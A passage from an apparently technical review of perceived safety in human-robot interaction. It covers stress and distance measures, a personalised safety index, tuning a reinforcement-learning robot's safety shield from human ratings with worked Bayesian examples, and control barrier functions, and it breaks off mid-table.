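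Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, measured both kinds of signal in 17 people sitting in an apartment while one or two four-legged robots walked through it. Each person had eight encounters, with a relaxing nature video before and after as a baseline. In within-person comparisons, skin conductance peaks were more frequent with robots present than during the videos (F = 13.5, p < 0.001), and more frequent when the robots were travelling through the apartment than when they were searching it (F = 6.0, p = 0.016). Whether people sat alone or together made no detectable difference (p = 0.50). Two robots seemed more stressful than one in the data pooled across participants, but not in the within-person comparison (p = 0.14).

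The baseline was a relaxing video, and almost anything is more arousing than that, so the first result does not show that the robots made people feel unsafe. The difference between travelling and searching is better evidence, because the robots were present in both cases. Gupta and colleagues suggest that searching robots spent more time near people, who got used to them.

They also trained a program to recognise the encounters from the signals, testing it each time on a person whose data it had not used. It identified 82.5% of the robot encounters and 70% of the baselines. Telling one robot from two was harder. With three categories to choose from, the program correctly identified 47% of the single-robot encounters and 57% of the two-robot ones.

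Akalin and colleagues tried to predict the safety ratings in their quiz experiment. A program using the wristband signals predicted whether a person's rating was above or below that person's own average with 79% accuracy, compared with at most 57% using facial expressions. But they had to discard the signals of 11 of the 27 people because of poor quality. They also seem to have tested the program on other moments from the same people and parts of the quiz it was trained on, which is much easier than predicting how a new person feels.

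### Distance, and why behaviour can differ from ratings

The usual behavioural measure of perceived safety is how close people let the robot come, or how close they go to it. Researchers often compare these distances with the zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall described for interactions between people: intimate up to 0.46 metres, personal up to 1.2, social up to 3.7 and public beyond that. Distance appeals to designers because the shield can control it directly.

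People's behavior around a robot doesn't always change when their ratings of it do. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) had 21 people walk past a Spot robot 32 times each, either head-on in a corridor or where two paths crossed. In half of the walks the robot was "dominant", trotting on straight legs with its arm raised. In the other half it was "submissive", crawling on bent legs with its arm pulled in. On an eight-scale questionnaire, people gave the submissive robot 3.5 and the dominant one 3.2 (p < 0.001). But they kept practically the same distance from both (p = 0.5), and the time the person and robot took to get past each other did not differ significantly (p = 0.07). Who went first at the crossing did not differ significantly either; the person did in 81.5% of trials.

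The ratings may still matter even though nobody acted on them, because the design of the experiment could explain why behaviour didn't change. The corridor was 1.2 metres wide, so a frightened person had hardly any room to keep further away. Everyone was told to walk to a mark on the floor and not to collide with the robot, which would make them behave alike. They also filled in the questionnaire after all 32 walks, when the two postures were easy to compare, whereas on each walk they were just trying to get past. One participant worried about touching the tall robot when swinging their arms, a discomfort that need not affect the distance they kept.

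The reverse can also happen. People may walk round a robot out of politeness, as they would round a person with a trolley. They may also stand close to it because they are curious or because they trust it more than it deserves (a later section covers overtrust). Neither measure can replace the other, and if they disagree, a designer should first check whether people were free to move.

### What changes the ratings

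People usually feel safer when a robot is slower and further away, but the speed and distance they prefer depend on the situation. Rubagotti and colleagues cite a recommendation by Arai and colleagues that an industrial arm stay at least 2 metres from a worker and move no faster than 0.5 metres per second. People working with a wheeled robot preferred it to be roughly 0.5 to 0.8 metres away, but when they were busy with something else, it could bother them if it was less than 3 metres away.

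People accept a faster robot if it is further away, and a faster robot does need more distance to stop. But a slower robot doesn't always seem safer. When Dehais and colleagues had a robot hand people a bottle, the medium speed seemed safest and most comfortable. At the slow speed, people tried to grab the bottle before the robot had finished moving.

Predictable movement improves perceived safety in most of the surveyed studies, sometimes more than politeness does. Syrdal and colleagues found that people were less comfortable with a robot that adapted to them than with one that treated them as obstacles, because they could not tell what the adaptive robot would do. Warnings have mixed effects. Arai and colleagues found that advance notice of a robot arm's movements reduced strain, but when Chen and colleagues had a robot wipe the forearms of 56 people, those who got a spoken warning were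 less comfortable.

Unpredictable behaviour had little effect on perceived safety in a quiz experiment by Akalin and colleagues. The robot, Pepper, announced an error, went to sleep for 30 seconds, then drove up to the seated player with an alarm sounding and opened and closed its hands. The average safety rating was 3.54, not significantly below the 3.70 for the normal game. The rating fell to 2.97 when the robot came close and kept demanding answers to sums, and to 2.90 when it stopped responding and marked correct answers wrong. Akalin and colleagues think people tolerate brief oddities that don't affect the robot's main task. A quiz robot is not very threatening, so this may not apply to a heavy machine.

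Larger robots generally seem less safe. Posture also affects perceived safety, but not in the same way for everyone. One person in the Spot experiment preferred the dominant robot because the crouching one looked like an animal about to pounce.

Experience usually makes people more relaxed. Walters and colleagues found that people who had worked with a robot before came within 51 centimetres of it on average, while newcomers stopped at 73. But in Hashimoto and colleagues' experiment, the 11 people who had met Spot in person rated it lower than the 10 who knew it only from photos and videos (3.3 against 3.5, p = 0.03). The groups are small, and what happened in the earlier encounters probably matters. One participant felt less comfortable close to the robot after seeing what looked like a stumble.

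Perceived safety varies with personality, but a designer could not set a shield for someone from a personality test. In the quiz experiment, people who scored higher on neuroticism felt less safe (a correlation of −0.56), and men felt safer than women (3.67 against 3.06). Hu and colleagues, whom Rubagotti and colleagues also cite, found no effect of gender. Molan and colleagues measured people's general dislike of robots in every experiment, and its correlation with perceived danger ranged from a non-significant 0.19 to 0.55.

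### A physical safety index with a personal parameter

Pandey and colleagues instead estimate a number for each person from that person's own ratings. They start from a physical measure, the generalised safety index, which runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe):

$$\text{GSI}=q^{\rho},\qquad q=\frac{d-b-D_{\min}}{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between robot and person, and $b$ is the stopping distance. If the two are approaching each other at speed $v$ and the robot's strongest braking is $A_{\max}$, then $b=v^2/2A_{\max}$. If they are moving apart at speed $v$, then $b=-v^2/2A_{\max}$. $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ come from Hall's zones and are 0.46 and 3.7 metres. The fraction is therefore the distance left after braking, minus the intimate zone, divided by the 3.24 metres between the two limits. A fraction below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.

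The exponent $\rho$ is the personal parameter. At $\rho=1$, the index is purely physical. A smaller $\rho$ raises the index at close range, which suits people who don't mind the robot being near, and a larger $\rho$ lowers it.

Suppose a robot approaches at 0.75 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, a rate invented for this example. It needs 0.28 metres to stop. At a distance of 2 metres, the fraction is (2 − 0.28 − 0.46)/3.24, or 0.39. The table shows the resulting index for three values of $\rho$ from the experiment, and the distance at which a shield with a minimum index of 0.5 would have to act.

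| Person | $\rho$ | Index at 2 metres | Distance for an index of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person waiting for transport | 0.29 | 0.76 | 1.0 m |
| Average bystander | 0.97 | 0.40 | 2.3 m |
| Bystander with the highest $\rho$ | 2.87 | 0.07 | 3.3 m |

The parameter $\rho$ clearly makes a practical difference, but it cannot change which situations count as safer, because raising numbers between 0 and 1 to a positive power preserves their order. Everyone's personal index therefore ranks situations in the same order as the physical index. It cannot describe someone who minds speed but not closeness, or someone who is still afraid at 4 metres. For a shield with a fixed threshold, choosing $\rho$ means choosing a personal threshold on the physical index: requiring 0.5 with $\rho=0.29$ is the same as requiring 0.09 with $\rho=1$. A personal threshold can still be useful, and it is easy to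 put into a shield.

Pandey and colleagues fitted $\rho$ in a simulated medical evacuation with 61 people, mostly students. A wheeled robot drove along an 11-metre route at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75 metres per second, twice at each speed. Thirty-one participants played casualties, whom the robot collected and carried, and the other 30 were bystanders. After each run, participants rated how safe they had felt as the robot approached, and the researchers chose the $\rho$ that brought each person's index closest to these ratings.

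The fitted index correlated with people's separate rating of overall safety at 0.45 for bystanders and 0.51 for casualties, so it accounts for about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in those ratings. Even these correlations may overstate how well the index works, because the ratings used to fit $\rho$ came from the same people after the same runs. Pandey and colleagues do not report the obvious check, which is how much worse the index does with $\rho$ fixed at 1. The robot used $\rho=1$ throughout, so the experiment does not show that a robot with personal settings makes anyone feel safer.

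A low $\rho$ means that someone felt safer than the robot's distance would suggest, which is different from feeling safe. Casualties had a much lower average $\rho$ than bystanders, which Pandey and colleagues take as a sign that casualties were more comfortable with the robot close to them. But casualties rated the approach as less safe (3.85 against 4.29 out of 5). The likely explanation is that the robot came closer to them, which made the physical index low, so even a mediocre rating required a small $\rho$ to match it.

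Between the first and second run, the casualties' average index fell from 0.88 to 0.83, and Pandey and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure made them feel less safe. But the casualties' own ratings of the approach rose from 3.58 to 4.11. If each person has a single $\rho$, as the method describes, the index can fall only because the robot's distance or speed changed. The direct ratings seem to be a better measure of how safe people felt, and they suggest that the casualties got used to the robot. The bystanders' ratings barely changed (4.29 and 4.30).

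Pandey and colleagues also sorted people by their index and found four groups of casualties and five of bystanders, with one outlier in each role. They hope a robot could use a few standard profiles instead of individual settings. Five of the nine groups contain only two to four people, so another sample could easily produce different groups.

### From a measure to a shield setting

A designer can use a rating only if it depends on something the shield controls. If people give a robot a low score because its arm is raised, as in the Spot experiment, a shield that responds by keeping a greater distance will slow the robot down without addressing the cause. The safest approach is to vary one shield parameter at a time and keep everything else the same, as Song and colleagues did with their seven speeds. In *Influence of robot motion and human factors on users' perceived safety*, Nertinger,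 Kirschner and colleagues (2023) describe a scheme that links people's reactions directly to the robot's speed. Their "Expectable Motion Unit" scales the speed according to the robot's distance from the person and how often people are startled at that combination of speed and distance. They expect its reliability to vary from person to person.

The measure also has to give the same result when nothing has changed. Cronbach's alpha only shows that the answers given on one occasion agree with each other, so it does not establish this. The casualties' ratings rose by half a point between two runs at the same speed, more than the effect of Spot's posture or of quadrupling its speed. A designer who tested a strict setting first and a loose one second could conclude that people preferred the loose one, when they had only got used to the robot. Randomizing the order of settings and repeating runs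 reduce this risk. Koay and colleagues found that people let a robot come closer at the end of five weeks than at the beginning, so a setting also needs checking again later.

People would disagree about how safe a robot seems even if the measure were perfectly repeatable. In the in-person test by Molan and colleagues, participants' scores for the fast and slow robots differed by 0.28 on average, and the reported statistics imply that this difference had a standard deviation of about 0.5 across participants. If the differences were normally distributed, about three people in ten found the fast robot no more dangerous than the slow one. Koert and colleagues tested a robot arm that avoided people by adjusting the timing of its movements, and one group of participants found this safe while another found it unsafe. An average would hide that split and might suit neither group.

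In the table above, the average bystander's setting lets the robot come a metre closer than the most cautious bystander would accept, while the most cautious bystander's setting keeps it 3.3 metres from everyone as it approaches. Neither setting would let it pass anybody in a corridor 2.1 metres wide. Personal settings avoid this compromise only if the robot can recognise the people it meets and meets them one at a time.

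## Setting a shield's strictness from people's ratings

A robot that meets many strangers needs one shield setting for all of them. Marta and colleagues proposed choosing it from people's ratings. They train the robot under a shield, show people example rollouts and ask them to grade how safe the behaviour looks. Based on these grades, they make the shield stricter or looser and continue training, and they repeat the process until the setting stops changing. This is early work, tested on only two tasks, and the shield has a single adjustable number in each.

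The other option in Linard's lecture is to put perceived safety into the reward. But the agent could then give up some of that reward for a quicker delivery, as with the collision penalty in the first section. A shield's setting is also easier to discuss, because people in the corridor can picture 1.2 metres but not a weight in a reward function.

### Training under an adjustable shield

The method has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the agent learns by trial and error as usual, but under a shield whose strictness depends on the parameter θ. In the first test task, which uses a simulated spacecraft, the shield limits main engine commands to between −θ and θ. If θ is 0.85 and the policy would otherwise choose 0.95, the command is 0.85. In the second task, a mobile robot moves among people, and θ is the minimum distance it must keep from them.

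The policy can adapt to the shield because the shield is active during training. If the minimum distance were added only after training, the robot would keep driving at people and the shield would keep stopping it. A robot that trains with the limit can learn to go round them, as the shielded arm did in Thumm and Althoff's second experiment. People then rate the adapted behaviour, which is what they would encounter in the corridor.

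The grades can help to set θ only if the rollouts depend on it. The rollouts usually will when the reward favours short routes, because the policy then runs close to the limit. If the shortest path passes 0.6 metres from someone and θ is 1 metre, the robot will pass at about 1 metre. But in a wide hall, where the shortest path stays 3 metres from everyone, robots with θ at 0.5 and 1.5 metres would drive the same route, so raters couldn't tell the two settings apart.

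### Turning grades into distances

In the outer loop, people grade the rollouts on a scale from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe". A grade shows which way θ should move but not how far, so the designer has to supply the size of the step. Pek, one of the paper's co-authors, sets out the arithmetic in his lecture. It starts from $\mu_h$, the current guess at the value people want, and converts each grade $g$ into a number near it:

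$$\text{map}(g)=\begin{cases}\mu_h-\dfrac{|H|\,\delta}{2} & \text{if } g=\text{very unsafe}\\[4pt] \mu_h & \text{if } g=\text{fine}\\[4pt] \mu_h+\dfrac{|H|\,\delta}{2} & \text{if } g=\text{very safe}\end{cases}$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of grades on the scale and $\delta$ is a step size (unrelated to the $\delta$ of probabilistic shields). The remaining grades fall in between.

These signs suit the spacecraft because lowering its engine limit makes the shield stricter. A minimum distance gets stricter as it increases, so the designer has to swap the signs, or the robot would come closer each time somebody complained.

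An invented example uses a scale with five grades, a current guess of 1 metre and a step of 0.08 metres. The two extreme grades lie 5 × 0.08 / 2 = 0.2 metres from the guess. The grades are evenly spaced, so the next two lie 0.1 metres from it.

| Grade | Minimum distance it implies |
|---|---|
| Very unsafe | 1.2 m |
| Unsafe | 1.1 m |
| Fine | 1.0 m |
| Safe | 0.9 m |
| Very safe | 0.8 m |

The target grade is therefore "fine", and a grade of "very safe" makes the robot less cautious. This fits the aim of Marta and colleagues, who want policies with "a desired level of conservativeness" rather than the safest-looking robot possible. But the wording could mislead raters, because someone who answers "very safe" as praise gets a robot that comes 20 centimetres closer. A top grade of "overly safe", as on Pandey and colleagues' scale, would fit better, since the calculation treats the top grade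 as a sign of too much caution.

### Updating the belief about θ

The next step is to fit a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to the converted grades of the $N$ people. Its mean is their average, and its variance is their average squared distance from that mean, unless this is below a floor $\sigma^2_{\min}$:

$$\mu_h'=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{map}(g_j),\qquad \sigma_h'^2=\max\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\text{map}(g_j)-\mu_h'\big)^2,\ \sigma^2_{\min}\Big)$$

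The variance floor matters when people agree. Without it, if everyone answered "fine", the variance would be zero, and the method would treat 1 metre as exactly right and never adjust it.

A second bell curve describes the current belief about θ, with mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_\theta^2$. To update it, the computer draws $n$ samples from the curve fitted to the grades and combines them with the old belief by Bayes' rule. If the samples average $\bar x$ and the fitted curve has variance $\sigma^2$, the new belief is again a bell curve, with

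$$\hat\sigma_\theta^2=\frac{1}{\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2}+\dfrac{1}{\sigma_\theta^2}},\qquad \hat\mu_\theta=\hat\sigma_\theta^2\left(\frac{\mu_\theta}{\sigma_\theta^2}+\frac{n\bar x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean, with weight $1/\sigma_\theta^2$, and the sample average, with weight $n/\sigma^2$. The less uncertain of the two therefore counts for more.

Suppose the designer initially believes that the right distance is about 1 metre, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Five people grade a rollout. Two answer "unsafe", two "fine" and one "very unsafe", which the table converts to 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 metres. The average is 1.08 and the variance is 0.0056, which the designer's floor raises to 0.01. The computer draws five samples, and say that they also average 1.08. The old belief then has a weight of 1/0.09, or 11.1, against 5/0.01, or 500, for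 the samples. The new mean is

$$\frac{11.1\times 1.0+500\times 1.08}{511.1}\approx 1.078\text{ metres,}$$

and the new standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/511.1}$, or about 0.044 metres. Five people have moved the setting by 8 centimetres and cut the uncertainty to about a seventh. A more confident designer, starting from a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, would have ended up at 1.044.

A standard deviation of 4.4 centimetres is very small for five people's grades on a coarse scale. It depends on $n$, the number of samples the computer draws, which the formula does not tie to the number of people. Drawing 500 samples from the same fitted curve would reduce the standard deviation to 4.5 millimetres, even with the same five grades.

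Drawing only once per person removes this false precision but adds noise. The average of five random draws from this curve has a standard deviation of 4.5 centimetres, so it could easily have been 1.03 or 1.13 metres instead of 1.08. Putting the five converted grades straight into the formula would avoid both problems.

Repeated rounds inflate the certainty too. If the same five people grade ten rounds, they are counted as fifty people, and the estimate's standard deviation falls to 1.4 centimetres. But suppose the distances that people in the building want have a standard deviation of 40 centimetres. The average of any five people will then typically be about 18 centimetres away from the building's average, and the designer can reduce that error only by asking more people, not by asking the same five again.

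### Deciding when to stop

Pek's rule is to continue training until the Kullback–Leibler divergence is small enough. This is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero if they are identical. Applied to the belief before and after an update, it equals

$$\text{KL}=\ln\frac{\sigma_\theta}{\hat\sigma_\theta}+\frac{\hat\sigma_\theta^2+(\hat\mu_\theta-\mu_\theta)^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2}-\frac12.$$

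The update from 1.0 to 1.078 metres gives a divergence of 1.46. If everyone rates the next robot "fine", the divergence falls to 0.09, and another round of "fine" ratings lowers it to 0.04. If the designer's threshold is 0.05, the process stops after that round.

A longer example shows how the loop behaves when the first guess is far off. Five people all want the robot to stay 1.5 metres away. They answer "fine" if it is within 5 centimetres of that distance, "unsafe" if it is 5 to 15 centimetres too close, and "very unsafe" if it is closer still. They answer "safe" and "very safe" for the matching ranges farther away. The values in the table come from applying the formulas exactly as written, with the same starting belief, step and variance as before, and assuming that the samples always average exactly to the fitted mean.

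| Round | Distance the robot kept | Everyone's grade | Mean fitted to the grades | New distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | Very unsafe | 1.20 m | 1.20 m | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.20 m | Very unsafe | 1.40 m | 1.30 m | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.30 m | Very unsafe | 1.60 m | 1.40 m | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1.40 m | Unsafe | 1.70 m | 1.47 m | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.47 m | Fine | 1.70 m | 1.52 m | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.52 m | Fine | 1.70 m | 1.55 m | 1.2 |
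| 7 | 1.55 m | Fine | 1.70 m | 1.57 m | 0.7 |
| 8 | 1.57 m | Safe | 1.60 m | 1.57 m | 0.03 |

In rounds 5 to 7 everyone is content, but the distance keeps growing because the formula measures each grade from $\mu_h$. The early complaints had already pushed $\mu_h$ to 1.7 metres while θ lagged behind, so the distance people called "fine" was actually about 1.5 metres. The process stops in round 8, when the divergence drops below 0.05. The distance was about to start shrinking, and the robot is left keeping 7 centimetres further away than anyone wanted.

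That error is small, and the designer can prevent it by measuring each grade relative to the value of θ used in the rollout that the person saw. In the same example, the distance then rises more slowly and reaches 1.46 metres after nine rounds. Everyone rates that distance "fine", and it stays there. The divergence remains above 0.2 while people complain and falls below 0.01 once they stop. So if the raters agree and are grading what they saw, a small divergence is a reasonable sign that they have stopped complaining.

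Each round adds weight to the old belief, so by the ninth round a unanimous "unsafe" rating moves the distance by only about a centimetre. That is reasonable if people always want the same thing, but too slow if new people move into the building or the old ones get used to the robot. In those cases, the designer should widen the belief again before asking for more ratings.

Measuring grades from what people saw also matters when the method collects feedback on several policies at the same time. Marta and colleagues report that it can do this, which is useful because training is slow and people's time is limited. But "unsafe" means something different for a robot that keeps 0.7 metres away than for one that keeps 1.3 metres away, and the designer loses this difference by converting both grades relative to the same $\mu_h$.

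### The spacecraft test

The first test used Lunar Lander, a standard benchmark in which the agent fires a main engine and side engines to land a spacecraft in a goal region. "Unsafe" meant exceeding an 85% limit on main engine use. A program simulated the raters and produced their grades.

According to Pek, θ converged to the optimal value. He compared three agents over 5,000 training episodes: one with the learned limit, one with the optimal limit from the start, and one without a shield. He concludes that human knowledge and shielding together improve learning.

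This is a sensible first check because the designer knows the right answer and can see whether the loop finds it. But nobody is near the spacecraft, and a limit on engine use has little to do with whether anyone feels in danger. A stricter limit is also not always safer, since a lander with too little thrust cannot slow its fall. The test shows that the arithmetic can recover a number from grades that a program computed from that number.

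Pek also made some of the grades random. With 10%, 30% and 50% randomness, the belief still converged but needed more episodes. This is the main evidence for Marta and colleagues' claim that their method is robust to noisy feedback.

If a random grade is equally likely to be any grade on the scale, the random grades average out to "fine", which leaves θ where it is. When half the grades are random, a group that would otherwise have raised the distance by 10 centimetres raises it by about 5. The loop still moves θ towards the same value, but more slowly.

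Averaging does not remove errors that all point the same way. If raters get used to the robot as they watch more rollouts, as the casualties in Pandey and colleagues' study seemed to, they will eventually call a robot "fine" that they would have called "unsafe" at the start. The average rating shifts with them, the divergence falls, and the final setting is too loose for someone who meets the robot for the first time. More raters would not help unless some of them were new to the robot.

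The timing of the grading also matters more with real raters than with simulated ones. Pek plots the belief about the engine limit over 200 episodes and the training over 5,000, so θ seems to settle long before the policy does. A program that checks engine use can easily grade a half-trained policy, but people would probably mark down a robot that wobbles and keeps changing course. That would make θ stricter because of clumsiness that further training would have removed.

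### The robot among people

In the second task, a mobile robot has to reach a goal without running into people. It senses its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Here θ sets the robot's minimum distance from people. Marta and colleagues ran two user studies on this task and report that the method converged to policies that people perceived as safe.

This result is more important, because for real people there is no correct answer that a designer could look up, but it is also harder to interpret. People who helped tune a robot may approve of it partly because they watched it respond to their grades. The loop also stops when the average grade approaches "fine", so a good final average is nearly guaranteed whenever the procedure works.

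The strongest evidence for such a method would come from people who took no part in the tuning. They would rate robots at the final setting, somewhat closer, and somewhat further away, in random order and without knowing which was which. If the final setting did no better than a fixed textbook distance, such as the 1.2 metres at which Hall's personal zone ends, the tuning would not be worth the effort. Running this comparison in person instead of on video would help.

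The result would also apply only to that robot and task. Linard notes that the distance people keep from a robot depends on whether it looks like a person, an animal or a machine, what they are doing with it, and whether it is physically present. A designer who moves the same shield to a taller robot has to start the outer loop again, but could use the old result as the initial belief.

### When people disagree

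A single bell curve can hide disagreement between raters. Suppose ten people rate the robot. Five want it to stay 1.5 metres away, and the other five are happy with 0.5 metres and find anything more a waste of time. The robot starts at 1 metre. The first five answer "very unsafe", which is converted to 1.2 metres, and the others answer "very safe", which is converted to 0.8 metres. The average is 1 metre, so θ doesn't change.

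With ten samples per round, the divergence falls below 0.05 in the third round and the process stops. If it continued for ten rounds, the belief would have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. But half the people still find the robot very unsafe, and nobody asked for 1 metre. The standard deviation measures how precisely the method has estimated the group's average, and gives little information about any individual member.

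The result is not a fair average of what people want, because the grades have a top and a bottom, so someone who wants another 50 centimetres counts the same as someone who wants another 20. In a split like this, the designer's first guess determines the outcome. If the robot had started at 0.7 metres, the first five would still have answered "very unsafe" and the others "very safe", and θ would have stayed at 0.7. The same would have happened with a start at 1.3 metres.

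The cap also leads a designer who looks at the fitted curve to underestimate how much people disagree. The distances people want have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, but the converted grades have one of only 0.2. It is better to look at the grades themselves, since five "very unsafe" and five "very safe" grades are hard to mistake for rough agreement.

A small minority has even less influence. If nine out of ten people answer "fine" and one answers "very unsafe", that one person moves the average by at most 2 centimetres a round. That person might walk with a stick and be unable to step aside quickly, in which case their judgement of the danger is probably better informed than the others'.

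Instead of the average, the designer could use, for example, the smallest distance at which 90% of people answer "fine" or better. This gives complaints about danger priority over complaints about slowness, which seems right for a safety rule. For the split group, that distance would be about 1.5 metres, too wide for the robot to pass anyone in the corridor. Someone would then have to decide whether the robot should wait or stay out altogether, because the fitted curve doesn't determine that. Shields fitted to one person, which the next section covers, avoid the problem when the robot works with the same person every day.

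### Complaints about something else

A grade also doesn't include the reason for it, as with the raised arm in the Spot experiment. If people answer "unsafe" because the robot is too fast, the loop can only increase the distance. People who would have been happy with a slow robot at 0.8 metres may end up with a fast one at 2 metres or more, and the belief about θ still converges.

Adding a second parameter for speed would help only partly, because the designer would still have to vary the two separately. Each added parameter means more combinations to train and more rollouts for people to watch. This is a good reason to start with one parameter, though which parameter the designer chooses then matters as much as the value it is set to.

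The parameter can also be a probability instead of a distance. In Pranger and Könighofer's lava experiment, the designer limited the probability of falling in, and this limit determined how far the agent stayed from the edge. People could rate such rollouts without being told about probabilities, and the outer loop could adjust the limit. But a setting that people find comfortable could correspond to a much higher risk than they would accept if they knew the number.

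### Which rollouts people see, and who answers

The grades also depend on which rollouts the designer picks. Suppose that in one of every 200 rollouts, somebody steps out of a doorway right in front of the robot. If the designer picks five rollouts at random, there is about a 2.5% chance that any of them includes this event. Without it, the grades reflect only ordinary trips, and people may approve a distance that is far too small for the rare case. A verified shield would cover this event if its model included it, but Marta and colleagues give up this worst-case guarantee. That loss is discussed in a later section.

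*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) selects which rollouts to show the human evaluator. It requests feedback only when the agent produces a rollout unlike its earlier ones, and stops when no new kinds appear. The method achieved near-optimal performance on several simulated safety benchmarks and in realistic self-driving scenarios. It learns to judge individual states instead of learning a single shield parameter, but the same selection rule could work in the outer loop. The designer would then have two conditions for stopping: the belief has settled, and the robot has stopped producing new behaviour. If the doorway case came up during training, the second condition would prompt a request for feedback even if the belief had already settled.

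People may not give any feedback at all. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment that compared two ways of collecting feedback. One group of 23 people gave feedback whenever they wanted to, and another group of 21 gave it when the system showed them a prompt with two buttons. The researchers excluded four more people who completed the session without giving any feedback. They also measured perceived safety, mental workload and sense of control, since a feedback procedure could affect all three.

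In a two-loop method, the average leaves out people who give no feedback. If people mostly give feedback when something bothers them, the shield ends up stricter than the group as a whole would like. Asking everyone about every rollout avoids this but takes more of their time, and tired raters may start pressing the same button every time.

Two buttons would also change where the loop settles. Without a "fine" rating, θ moves until equal numbers of people press each button, at which point half the group considers the robot unsafe. This is the normal result with two buttons, but it happens with a five-grade scale only if people disagree.

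### Changing the shield quickly

Every new value of θ requires a new shield. This is trivial for an engine limit, because the shield only compares two numbers. It is much harder for the shields in the second section, where the computer solves a game to find the safe actions. Changing the minimum distance changes the game, so the computer would have to solve it again after each round of grading.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) shortens the time needed to update a formal shield when its specification changes while the robot is running. Its method does most of the computation in advance, which took a few minutes in the experiments. Adapting the shield then took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, while computing a new one from scratch was up to five times slower. In the tests, a robot moved through unknown territory, and the specification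 changed whenever it discovered a new obstacle. The method did not use people's ratings.

But a rating could change the specification just as a new obstacle does. The outer loop would choose the minimum distance, and the formal method would supply a shield that enforces it within the model. People would still determine how strict the rule is, and the designer could prove that the robot follows it. A delay of a few seconds would be acceptable between rounds of grading, but too long for a robot that has to adjust to each person as they come round a corner.

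### What Marta's thesis adds

Marta's (2025) doctoral thesis at KTH, *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, places shields from human feedback in a larger research programme. Marta notes that most earlier safety research used discrete states and actions, such as the cells of a grid. The thesis extends these shields to continuous states and actions, including those in social navigation, where positions and speeds can take any value.

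The two-loop approach compresses everything people want into one number and needs a lot of their time. The other methods in the thesis address these two weaknesses. Marta argues that a single reward value cannot capture most human goals, so the thesis separates goals that the designer can specify in advance, such as reaching a waypoint, from those that only people can judge. For the latter, people see two rollouts and choose the one they prefer. They don't have to decide what "fine" means, and they may find comparing easier than grading a robot in isolation. But a person who prefers one rollout may still find both frightening, so comparisons alone don't establish where "safe enough" begins.

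A related method combines these comparisons with a large language model that interprets people's written explanations of their choices. This could help with the complaint about speed, because a designer who reads "it came at me too fast" knows that distance is the wrong thing to adjust.

Two more methods reduce the number of questions. The first selects the rollouts whose comparison would be most informative, based partly on how uncertain the current model is. In the corridor, the designer would learn more by asking whether people prefer 1.0 or 1.2 metres than by asking whether they prefer 2 metres or 10 centimetres, since the answer to the second question is obvious.

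The second reuses a reward function from an earlier task through low-rank adaptation. The designer keeps the weights of the old neural network fixed and trains only a small correction to them. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. A rank-4 correction is the product of a 256-by-4 matrix and a 4-by-256 matrix, which together have only 2,048 numbers to learn. Learning fewer numbers should require fewer answers from people, so a designer who moves the robot from an office to a hospital would not have to start from scratch.

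These four methods learn or reuse rewards to influence which actions the agent chooses, whereas a shield restricts the actions available to it. A robot with a better reward will frighten people less often, but nothing stops it from passing close to someone when a shortcut earns more reward than the close pass loses. A robot could use both, with preferences for the many things people like or dislike about its behavior and a shield for the few limits that should always hold.

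The Stockholm group has continued in both directions. KTH's *Publications by Iolanda Leite*, which covers the co-author who supervised the thesis, lists a 2024 paper on shields that keep a robot's listening behaviour socially appropriate and a 2026 paper on clarifying constraints through feedback in ordinary language. The 2024 shields guard against inappropriate behaviour instead of unsafe behaviour. This suits a shield built on human judgement rather well, because whether behaviour is appropriate is not a physical fact that a proof could get wrong.

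## Barrier functions fitted to one person's sense of safety

When a robot works with the same person every day, its shield can follow that person's limits instead of a group average. Two research teams have built personal shields, one for a drone and one for robot arms. Both use control barrier functions, which suit the task because they handle continuous positions and speeds and let a designer change a limit without solving a game again.

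### The three conditions

A control barrier function assigns each state $s$ a number $h(s)$, which works as a safety margin. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, state three conditions that it has to meet:

1. In every safe state, $h(s)\ge 0$.
2. In every dangerous state, $h(s)<0$.
3. From any state with $h(s)\ge 0$, the robot's action leads to a next state $s'$ such that

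$$\frac{h(s')-h(s)}{\Delta t}+\alpha(h(s))\ge 0.$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the length of one time step, and $\alpha$ is a function that is zero at zero and always increases. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is a positive number. The third condition then becomes

$$h(s')\ge(1-\gamma\,\Delta t)\,h(s).$$

If $\gamma$ is 1 per second and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the robot may use at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each step. It always has some margin left, so it never enters a dangerous state. The steps have to be short because the condition would allow the margin to become negative if $\gamma\,\Delta t$ were above 1.

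### Why checking the distance is not enough

Suppose the corridor robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person who is standing still. The margin is $h=d-1$, where $d$ is the distance in metres. The robot's top speed is 3 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second.

A plain distance check permits any action that leaves the robot at least 1 metre from the person after the next step. At top speed the robot covers 0.3 metres per step. If it is 1.31 metres away, the check permits another step at full speed, which takes it to 1.01 metres. The check triggers braking only at that point, but the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop, so it hits the person at about 1.7 metres per second.

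The third condition limits how fast the margin may shrink. In this example the margin shrinks at the robot's speed $v$, so with $\gamma=1$ the condition is $v\le d-1$.

| Distance to the person | Margin $h$ | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
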